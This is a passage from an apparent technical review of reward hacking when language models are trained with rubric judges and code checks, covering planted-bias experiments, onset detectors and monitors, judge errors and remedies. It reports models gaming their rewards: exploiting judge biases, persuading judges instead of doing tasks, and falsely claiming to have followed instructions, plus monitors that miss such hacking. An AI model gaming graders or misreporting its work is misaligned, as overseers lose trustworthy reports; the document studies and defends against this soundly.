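The feature spread quickly after onset in five of the six runs with hacking, but slowly in the run with the format bias on VerInstruct. To find out why, Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained model to produce each feature, in 300 trials per feature. It produced the lexical feature every time, the tone in 98.7% of trials and self-praise in 95%, but the three-part format in only 66%. They conclude that the format spread slowly because it is harder for the model to produce.

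They also repeated two of the runs with a smaller and a larger bonus. Prevalence in this table is the share of outputs with the feature, and the last column gives the step at which it reached 60% for the lexical bias and 30% for the format bias:

| Run | $\alpha$ | Odds ratio | Onset | 20% prevalence | 60% or 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 139 | 168 |
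| | 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 93 | 111 |
| | 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 171 | 311 |
| | 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 171 | 311 |
| | 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 169 | 312 |

With a larger bonus, the policy learned to exploit the lexical bias sooner, though not in proportion to the bonus. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which a larger bonus also increases, and this dampens the bonus's effect.

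Making the bonus more than three times as large made almost no difference to the spread of the format. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model's ability was the bottleneck. But the bonus may not have caused the early growth at all. The clean judge may have scored the three-part structure higher, or the model may have drifted towards it. The share of three-part responses in the run without a bonus would help to settle this, but they don't report it.

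The onset of the format bias still moved from step 316 to step 262, probably because of how the paper defines onset. If the gap thresholds stayed the same, a third of outputs had to earn the bonus to produce a gap of 0.10 at $\alpha = 0.3$, but only a tenth had to at $\alpha = 1.0$.

The paper also overstates what these runs show about the odds ratio. It claims that features with lower ratios took longer to discover at every $\alpha$. Each dataset had only one bias, so the runs can't test this within a dataset. Between datasets, the opposite happened at $\alpha = 0.3$ and $1.0$, where the format bias had the higher odds ratio but took hold almost 200 steps later.

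### Finding the onset in training logs

Because CHERRL provides a reference onset for each run, Wang and colleagues could test how well different detectors find it. The main detector was their own agent, RHDA, which reads training logs with the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not how those totals divide into clean score and bonus. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what changed, measures how common the suspected feature is at several steps, and narrows down the step at which its frequency began to rise.

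Claude Code, a general coding agent, received the same logs and ran with four different models. Two simpler monitors used Qwen3.5-plus to read three examples, including the reasoning traces, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. They judged each step separately, and only one of them saw the scores. The errors below are totals over the onsets that each detector found:

| Detector | Onsets found | Total error (steps) | Error outside the reference range |
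|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 | 11 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 | 20 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 6 of 6 | 420 | 329 |
| step-by-step monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 | 172 |
| step-by-step monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 300 | 255 |

Both monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. A likely reason is that "feel free to ask" looks harmless at the end of one medical answer and becomes suspicious only when most answers end that way. OpenAI similarly writes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and that the habit became hard to miss only across several generations of models. The monitors read only 16 steps, which explains why they dated onsets poorly but not why they missed these runs, since the planted feature was common in the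 later outputs.

Showing the monitor the scores did not help it find more onsets. Its total error was larger with the scores, but this probably means little because both monitors' predictions typically varied by more than 100 steps across repeated tests, compared with about 8 for RHDA.

RHDA also read about 1.7 million tokens per run, compared with 0.1 million for the monitors, though it cost only about five cents. The amount of reading doesn't fully explain its accuracy, because Claude Code with the same Qwen model read even more and was less accurate. The choice of steps also matters. In an exploratory run with an older model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps and recognised the hacking, but put its onset at step 631 instead of 116.

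RHDA could date a bias accurately and still misidentify it. With Qwen3.5-397B, it dated the self-praise bias on HealthBench to within one step but labelled it a format template. It also labelled the "feel free" closings as self-praise, even though it cited that phrase as evidence. A developer who trusted such labels might fix the wrong part of the judge's prompt.

All six runs in this contest contained hacking. The contest did not test the detectors on the two runs in which the bias failed to take hold, or on the runs without a bonus, so their rate of false alarms is unknown. RHDA's tools also include checks for known kinds of shortcut, which may work better on planted biases than on the less obvious preferences of an ordinary judge.

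### When a code check supplies the link with success

A code check could link a feature with success just as a clean judge does. Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example are programs that pass or fail unit tests, and the feature is a confident closing summary. The summary appears in 14% of all outputs but in 20% of those that pass. Training on the tests alone would tend to make the summary more common, even though the tests don't check for it. If the reward also includes a judge with a slight preference for confident summaries, that preference would affect more outputs. A gate would not prevent this, because the summaries are most common among passing outputs. Once every output passes in most groups, the judge's preference could determine the advantages. This is an inference from CHERRL, which had no code check.

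Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, provide some evidence that selecting responses by score can spread a feature that the scorer slightly penalizes. They fine-tuned a model so that its better responses tended to contain the word "AI", then drew up to 16 responses per prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The word became more common among the selected responses, even with four outside reward models that gave higher scores to responses without it when the content was otherwise similar. In another test, with reward models trained on rankings of the model's own responses, the share of responses containing the word rose from 11.0% to 33.2% when those responses were only slightly better than the others, but did not rise when they were no better. These tests selected finished responses without training the model further, and they used no code check.

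Prime Intellect did use code checks, and its results complicate the inference. It trained a small Llama model to write short texts under rules such as "no commas" or "exactly five sentences". A program checked the rules, and the model earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the visible reward was the average over all the rules, the word appeared in half of the outputs after 58 steps. When a text had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, almost none did, and the word reached the same level after 38 steps. With only the easiest rule in force, every text passed, and it took 47 steps. In the last two cases, the code checks gave nearly all outputs the same score, so the word was the main difference left for training to reinforce.

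Another run added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. An output with the word could no longer satisfy every rule, so the odds-ratio account predicts that the word would spread later. Prime Intellect reports that the rule instead helped the word spread. It attributes this to the rule making the visible reward hard to improve, which left the hidden bonus as the easiest way to gain reward. Deng and colleagues offer a related explanation for why cheating appeared earlier when training began with easy problems. They suggest that the hard problems then came late, when few honest solutions were available to compete with the cheating.

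A code check can therefore make a feature more common if it accompanies passing outputs, but it can also slow the feature's spread by giving the model something else to improve. To measure the two effects separately, an experimenter could plant a bias in a judge, add a code check, and compare sets of prompts that have the same pass rate but different odds ratios.

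## Rubric gains that outside judges do not confirm

An experimenter who plants a bias in a judge knows what the model may learn to exploit. In ordinary training nobody knows this in advance, so researchers bring in other judges and look for disagreements. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI used this method in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their reward came from a rubric judge alone, with no code check. They found that the judge marked criteria as met when they were not, and that even accurate grading against the rubric rewarded responses that other judges considered worse.

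### Two training judges and three reference judges

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts from RubricHub, a public dataset with machine-written rubrics. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's responses to 300 test prompts with the same rubrics and instructions. Any gap between the training judge's score and the reference judges' scores therefore comes from different verdicts on the same criteria.

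The exploitation rate measures how much of the model's latest progress the reference judges reject. Let $N_k = 1$ if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $U_k = 1$ if all three reference judges reject it. With weights $w_k$, the rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 2 and 2. All three reference judges reject the criterion with weight 3, and two of the three reject one of the criteria with weight 2. The rate is 3/12, or 25%, because only unanimous rejections count. The rate excludes any criterion that the judge already credited at the previous checkpoint, even if that credit was wrong.

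The table shows the results and each judge's performance on the untrained model's responses. Wrong acceptances are the share of all verdicts on those responses in which the judge accepted what a majority of the reference judges rejected.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | Wrong acceptances | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
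| medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28% |

Under the weak judge, most of the late progress was spurious. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine. Under the strong judge, the rate did not trend upward.

Part of the rise may come from how newly credited criteria are defined. If the judge accepts a criterion, rejects it 25 steps later and then accepts it again, the criterion counts as newly credited twice. Once a model stops improving, such fluctuations make up a larger share of the new credits, so the rate can climb even if the model learns nothing new. But the scores from outside judges did fall. On HealthBench, the weak-judge model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of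 its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues write 25%, but their table gives 19%). The strong-judge model ended at 0.316. Training on the weak judge still left the model better at meeting rubrics than at the start.

The rates of 15% to 28% under the strong judge are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect mistakes by the reference judges. When human experts graded about 3,200 criteria per domain, GPT-OSS-120B matched them about as well as the reference judges did (F1 scores of 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, against 79.4 to 81.3).

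### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three kinds:

- Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%). A criterion asks for two separate pieces of advice, and the response gives only one.
- Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%). The response never makes the required statement, but the judge infers it from the context.
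- Imprecise matching (29.4%). The response covers the right topic or a related concept, but not the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty of grading with rubrics. However, they told GPT-5.4 to leave out the topic and state only which structural requirement the judge had failed to enforce. These instructions may have made different errors look alike.

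### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. The self-internalisation gap needs only the model in training and the rubrics. The model first writes responses $o$ with the rubric $C$ in its instructions. The gap compares how likely it finds those responses without the rubric and with it:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

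Here $x$ is the prompt and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A gap of −0.2 means that the model gives each token, on average, about 82% as much probability without the rubric as with it. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them.

This works only if the responses written with the rubric are good, and the reference judges confirmed that they were. In medicine under the weak judge, these responses scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while those written without the rubric never exceeded 0.38.

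Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score in every run, while the weak judge's score kept rising until about the end. But the practical benefit was small. Across the three model sizes trained on the weak judge in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of reference score out of 100, and stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81.

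### Accurate grading of an incomplete rubric

For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its responses with the base model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the base model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

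| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The self-internalisation gap kept shrinking until the end of the run, so it was no help in detecting the problem here. It shrank because it measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, including the rubric's omissions.

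The judges without the rubric had a prompt that listed the first five dimensions in the table and added that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate response. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the base model's style, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller reversal.

The reversal also depends on the subject and the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models on rubric rewards in four domains, then had two judges compare them with the untrained model without using a rubric. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model.

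Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on criteria that reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

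A more accurate judge cannot fix such an omission. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, none of which covers false statements. Response A meets six criteria and contains no errors. Response B adds material that meets two more criteria but includes three false claims. A perfect judge gives A 0.6 and B 0.8, so training favours B. A less accurate judge might miss the two extra criteria and score the responses equally, so in this case improving the judge makes it favour the wrong response more reliably. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists "missing criteria" as a separate defect, which occurs when a prompt implies a checkable requirement that no criterion covers.

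Omissions are probably only part of the explanation. In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Keeping the wording of the training criteria but grouping them, so that a group counted only if all its criteria were met, recovered a third of the loss. A plain sum lets a response make up for a missed decision with easy extras. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

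Another remedy is to add what is missing. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat the usual rubric score as recall $\mathrm{Rec}$, the share of wanted content that is present. They add precision $\mathrm{Prec}$, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and reward a weighted harmonic mean of the two. With equal weights this is

$$R = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Prec}\,\mathrm{Rec}}{\mathrm{Prec} + \mathrm{Rec}}$$

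If A has a precision of 0.9 and B of 0.5, A now scores 0.72 and B 0.62. On medical prompts, the new reward raised the trained model's win rate against the base model from 10.6% to 68.0%. The evaluation used Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free prompt, whose criteria are much the same as the new reward's, but Ryu and colleagues report that the preference held with other prompts. A judge also supplies the precision score, so its mistakes can open a new unintended channel.

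### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a rubric harder to exploit without changing it. At each training step, they ignore a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and compute the reward from the rest. A stock phrase that satisfies one vague criterion therefore earns its reward only some of the time. They score all rollouts for a prompt on the same criteria, so the scores remain comparable.

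They trained Qwen3 models on the same two RubricHub domains, with GPT-4o-mini as the only source of reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the reference judge on two benchmarks with their own rubrics. These are the results for 8 billion parameters:

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Peak reference score | Average, steps 400–600 | Criteria credited by the training judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
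| | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have scored ten points higher than the late average with dropout. The method is therefore most useful to developers who cannot tell when to stop. In medicine, dropping 60% lowered the late average to 27.7, below that of the run without dropout.

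The medical gains may be due to chance. The largest was 3.0 points, for a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 26.2 with half the criteria dropped and 23.2 without dropout. Yang and colleagues repeated only a few configurations, including this one with dropout, and its second run averaged 23.1. The science gains of six to seven points are larger than the difference between those two runs, but each comes from a single run.

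A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-duplicate cannot keep rewarding the same behavior. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But in the repeated configuration, ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair of runs, 26.2 to 25.1.

Neither variant can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Yang and colleagues show that dropout, averaged over the random selections, only shrinks each advantage by a constant factor before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. So if the full rubric favours response B, the average dropout reward does too. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

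### Judges that reason before scoring

A stronger judge often means one that reasons before it gives a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the strong training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. It graded the examples used to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. Some learned only to output a score from 0 to 9, while others also learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. Each judge then provided the entire reward for training other models, for up to 1,200 steps.

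Models trained with non-reasoning judges reached nearly the highest possible reward, but the scores the reference judge gave them eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this decline. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the reference judge's scores still fell.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores rose along with the reward. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring model had learned to persuade judges instead of doing the task. Its outputs also persuaded GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a fixed competitor.

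Training with reasoning judges that had not imitated the reference judge's reasoning did not produce such high reference scores. The imitation may have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses to the training judges, where the models learned to exploit them. A high score from a single reference judge is therefore weak confirmation, especially if the training judge learned from that judge. Three judges from different companies are safer, but they can still share a weakness.

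Agreement on a fixed test set was a poor guide to training outcomes in these experiments. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, yet training against them produced very different results. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) explain part of this for judges that compare mathematics answers with a reference answer. The reward for a bad habit depends on how often the starting model produces it, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A habit that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns more reward than one that appears in 0.5% and passes 95% of the time. They fine-tuned models to produce various empty answers at set rates, then trained them against seven judges. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the habit with the highest product spread first. The judge's acceptance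 rate alone identified that habit in six of them.

### What a code check could correct

Adding a code check to Mahmoud and colleagues' reward would probably not have changed much, because most of their criteria concern meaning. Counting items in a program seems likely to catch only the judge errors where a response listed too few, which made up about 3% of the errors. A program could also split a compound criterion into two questions for the judge and require both to pass, but the judge could still get either one wrong.

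A length limit is the easiest rule to add, and it would have kept the responses from almost tripling in length, but it might not have improved them in other ways. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cut the length of the medical answers by 42%, their score on the physicians' criteria did not improve. A length gate would also not help once nearly every response passes it, because the judge's errors would then determine the advantages as before.

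A code check helps much more when it can verify the answer itself. Lyu and colleagues counted an output as exploitation only if an answer checker rejected it, so a gate based on that checker would have removed the reward for every such output. A rule against one known trick is much weaker. In four runs, they added a rule that blocked one of the empty answers, and each time the model began exploiting another.

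Code can also check countable criteria that a judge gets wrong by reading. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a judge that can write and run short programs, for example to count words, and compared it with two rubric judges that only read. A model trained on one of the reading judges explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 of 541 test responses, while the base model did so in one. Training on that judge also lowered the share of prompts on which the model met every countable constraint from 72.1% to 63.4%. Training on the judge that runs programs instead raised the share to 76.0%, and the model made at most two such claims. But a model trained on the other reading judge made only one, so the lack of code cannot be the only cause of these claims.

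A program can also check that the passages a judge quotes as evidence appear in the response. *OPD Before RL* took the responses it had flagged for claims of correctness and regraded them with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the quotations lowered it to 0.40, so most of the correction came from the judge's new instructions.

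## Which interactions can be detected, and from which records

Most tests for interactions depend on saved records. For example, a program can check a judge's quotations only if someone has saved them. Some tests need two or three numbers per rollout, others need the judge's exact input, and the most conclusive one needs extra training runs. The records worth keeping depend partly on what the developer wants from the mixture of rewards. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of training with several goals at once, has useful theory on this.

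### Pareto fronts and weighted sums

In multi-objective decision-making, each policy (here, a model at some point in training) has a separate average score for each goal. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) when a weighted sum of the goals is enough to choose among these policies. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes such sums as the main workaround when language models train on several rewards.

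A weighted sum cannot select every policy on the front. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on the code check and the judge. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With a weight of $w$ on the code check and $1-w$ on the judge, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the third policy. If it scored 0.55 on both, any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

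Ye and colleagues provide a real example. In their caption reward, code set the judge's language score to zero if a caption was less than half as long as a reference caption or exceeded it by more than a set factor. They tried several factors, and also a penalty that grew linearly as the length left an accepted range. One benchmark measured correctness and completeness, and another had a model compare pairs of captions:

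| Length rule | Correctness and completeness | Pairwise preference |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 × reference | 46.1 | −17.7 |
| up to 2 × | 52.0 | −19.0 |
| up to 3 × | 54.0 | −62.7 |
| up to 4 × | 55.4 | −54.0 |
| up to 5 × | 54.8 | −72.0 |
| up to 6 × | 54.5 | −36.7 |
| linear penalty | 52.7 | −33.0 |

The model with a limit of 4 dominates those with limits of 3 and 5, and the other five models form the front. No weighted sum of the two benchmarks ranks the model with the linear penalty first, because that model beats the one with a limit of 2 only if a point of correctness is worth at least 20 points of preference, and beats the one with a limit of 6 only if a point of correctness is worth at most about 2. The exact shape of the front is uncertain because these seem to be single runs, and what looks like the same model with a limit of 2 has a different preference score, −12.0, elsewhere in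 the paper.

### Balance on average and balance within each response

A model could also follow the first policy half the time and the second policy the other half. Its average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.45, 0.45). Roijers and colleagues show that if only averages matter, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums select can always match or beat the policies that weighted sums miss. But each response from this mixture is either working but plain or polished but broken, so a user who receives one response doesn't benefit from the better average.

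Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, an early arrival on one day can make up for a late one on another, so the commuter can balance the goals over many journeys. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be good enough by itself. With a function $u$ that says how valuable a pair of scores is, the two standards are

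$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[V],\, \mathbb{E}[J]\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(V, J)\big]$$

When $u$ is the product, the half-and-half mixture scores 0.25 by the first standard and 0 by the second. When $u$ is a weighted sum, the two standards agree because, as *AETDICE* (2026) notes, a linear function gives the same result whether it is applied before or after taking the expectation. An unweighted sum of the code and judge scores therefore gives this mixture the same average reward as a model that produces polished, working responses half the time and plain, broken ones the other half.

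The product and the gate apply to each rollout separately, so they can reward balance within a response. Suppose 45% of the third policy's responses work and get full marks from the judge, and the rest fail on both counts. Its average reward under the product is 0.45, and the other two policies average 0. Under the gate $V(1+\lambda J)$, it averages $0.45(1+\lambda)$, while the plain policy that always works averages 1. The third policy scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 1.22, so with a typical weight such as 0.5, the plain policy still scores higher.

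### Why averages cannot audit a gate

For any set of rollouts, the mean of the product equals the product of the means plus the covariance:

$$\mathrm{mean}(VJ) = \mathrm{mean}(V)\,\mathrm{mean}(J) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, J)$$

The covariance is positive if the judge tends to score passing rollouts higher, and negative if it tends to score failing ones higher. Take four rollouts with $V = (1,1,0,0)$:

| Judge's scores | Mean of $V$ | Mean of $J$ | Covariance | Mean of $VJ$ |
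|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

A chart of the pass rate and the judge's average score would look identical whether every working output is polished or only failing outputs are.

The component averages limit the mean of $VJ$, which cannot exceed the smaller of the two or fall below their sum minus 1. If 95% of rollouts pass and the judge's average is 0.8, the mean of $VJ$ must lie between 0.75 and 0.80, so the averages nearly determine it. If 50% pass and the judge's average is 0.5, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The averages are therefore least informative while the model still fails often, which is when a gate matters most.

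If the logs also contain the average total reward, a developer can calculate the mean of $VJ$ under a gate by subtracting the pass rate from that average and dividing the result by $\lambda$. This calculation assumes that the gate works, which is what an audit should check. If the logs contain $V$, $J$ and the reward for each rollout, a developer can check the gate directly by looking for failed rollouts that received a positive reward.

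Such records would also show conclusively whether the judge gave any reward to the broken tools in Tam and colleagues' run. The published averages can only suggest an answer.

The records should also identify the prompt. Suppose four rollouts on an easy prompt have $V = (1,1,1,0)$ and $J = (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9)$, and four on a hard prompt have $V = (1,0,0,0)$ and $J = (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3)$. Within each prompt, the judge scores failures higher than passes, and the covariance is −0.0375. Over all eight rollouts, the covariance is +0.025, because both scores average higher on the easy prompt. GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt, so the pooled covariance has the wrong sign. The odds ratio in CHERRL is also affected by this problem.

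### The theorem on reward hacking

Records would matter less if a developer could prove in advance that raising the composite reward never lowers real quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rarely this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

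$$\bar R_1(\pi) < \bar R_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \bar R_2(\pi) > \bar R_2(\pi')$$

where $\bar R(\pi)$ is the average reward of a policy. In other words, moving from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current step. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means it includes some policy and every policy that differs slightly from it in any direction. Then two rewards can be unhackable only if one gives every policy in the set the same average reward or both rank all the policies identically. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. When a policy can change slightly in every direction, some small change will raise one average reward and lower the other,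 unless one is constant or both rise in exactly the same directions.

Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because both sets contain open sets. With a finite set of policies, there are unhackable pairs that rank policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in this finite-set result by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line.

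The definition applies to a mixture if the pass rate is treated as one reward and the composite as the other. Suppose policy A passes 80% of the time with an average judge score of 0.4, policy B passes 70% of the time with an average of 0.9, and each policy's judge average is the same for passing and failing outputs. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the sum gives A 1.00 and B 1.15, and the gate gives A 0.96 and B about 1.02. Moving from A to B therefore raises the composite reward and lowers the pass rate under either rule. A gate prevents failed outputs from earning reward, but a model can still increase its average reward by passing less often if its judge scores rise enough.

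The theorem does not imply that training will find such a trade, or that the loss would be large. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also say their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies with low proxy reward and high real quality, which training is unlikely to reach. The theorem also does not show that mixing rewards is dangerous, because it applies equally to a code check or a judge used alone.

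Its conditions may not hold for language models either. Text of limited length from a fixed vocabulary satisfies the finiteness condition. But there are far more possible texts than weights in any network, so the policies a network can represent probably don't contain an open set. For infinite policy sets that don't contain one, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows unhackable pairs and one that does not.

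*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier to check against records. Training counts as reward hacking only if the proxy correlates with true reward under a base policy and the trained policy ends up with lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the earlier one. If HealthBench scores stand in for true reward and the starting model is the base policy, the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on a weak judge did not hack its reward, because it ended above its starting point despite a late decline. The CHERRL model with the self-praise bias did hack its reward, because it ended below its starting point. A developer needs an outside score for the starting model to make this comparison.

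### Four tests

Hayes and colleagues explain why it helps to keep scores separate. If a robot breaks a vase, a single value function can only show that swerving would have been, say, 3.451 points worse. Separate values would show that swerving avoided the damage but raised the risk of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%, and a person could then disagree with the estimate or with the weight. The table applies this idea to the four places where the parts of a composite reward can affect each other:

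| Where the interaction enters | Record needed | Test | Cost | What it misses | Run on a real mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the judge's input | the judge's prompt and exact input, with trace and output stored separately | regrade with the trace hidden | two or more gradings per rollout | rare reactions, and thoughts the model no longer writes down | partly (OpenAI, with the rest of the reward undisclosed) |
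| the combining rule | $V$, $J$ and reward for every rollout, including failures | rescore the logs under another rule | almost nothing if the judge scored the failures | what the model would have learned under the other rule | not in these cases |
| normalisation | the same, plus the prompt and the advantage actually used | measure the judge's share of the advantage | almost nothing | whether the judge's distinctions reflect quality | a rough version (Tan and colleagues) |
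| each component changing which rollouts the other scores | outputs from the starting model and from several points in each run | train with each component alone | at least two extra runs, and many more with repeats | how the interaction arose, and effects smaller than the variation between runs | yes (Tan and colleagues, Peng and colleagues) |

Damani and colleagues also trained on each reward component alone, but they used a discriminator instead of a language-model judge. Other developers may have run the less demanding tests without publishing the results.

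**Regrading with the trace hidden.** The judge should grade each rollout twice with the trace and twice without it, since some of its scores will change even when the input doesn't. For GRPO, the important comparison is between how often hiding the trace changes the ranking within a group and how often regrading the same input does. OpenAI's comparison of judges measured overall agreement, which would miss a rare but consistent reaction to the trace. Detecting such a reaction in the average could take hundreds of thousands of pairs.

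**Rescoring logs under another rule.** In the earlier example of eight rollouts, three polished failures had an advantage of +0.38 under the sum. Rescoring the group with a gate changes this to −0.38. The share of failed rollouts with a positive advantage would reveal this problem directly and is easy to compute at every step. Rescoring cannot predict a whole run, because the two rules would soon produce different models and different rollouts. It also requires a judge's score for every failure. If Tam and colleagues' failed tools never reached the judge, someone would have to grade them before rescoring that run with a sum.

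A developer should first check that the logged scores reproduce the logged reward. In Tam and colleagues' run they do not. At step 5, even if every tool had received the full format score of 1, their formula would give at most 2.02 (1 + 0.662 + 0.5 × 0.722), but the logged reward is 2.12. The failure rate at step 6 also differs between the table of averages (23.9%) and the event logs (46 of 238 attempts, or 19.3%). Since 46 is about 23.9% of 192, the two figures probably have different denominators. Neither discrepancy changes the overall picture of the run, but both make it harder to work out how much reward a broken tool received.

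**The judge's share of the advantage.** Under a sum, the reward's variance within a group splits exactly into a part for the code check and a part for the judge. The judge's share is

$$s_J = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda J,\, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

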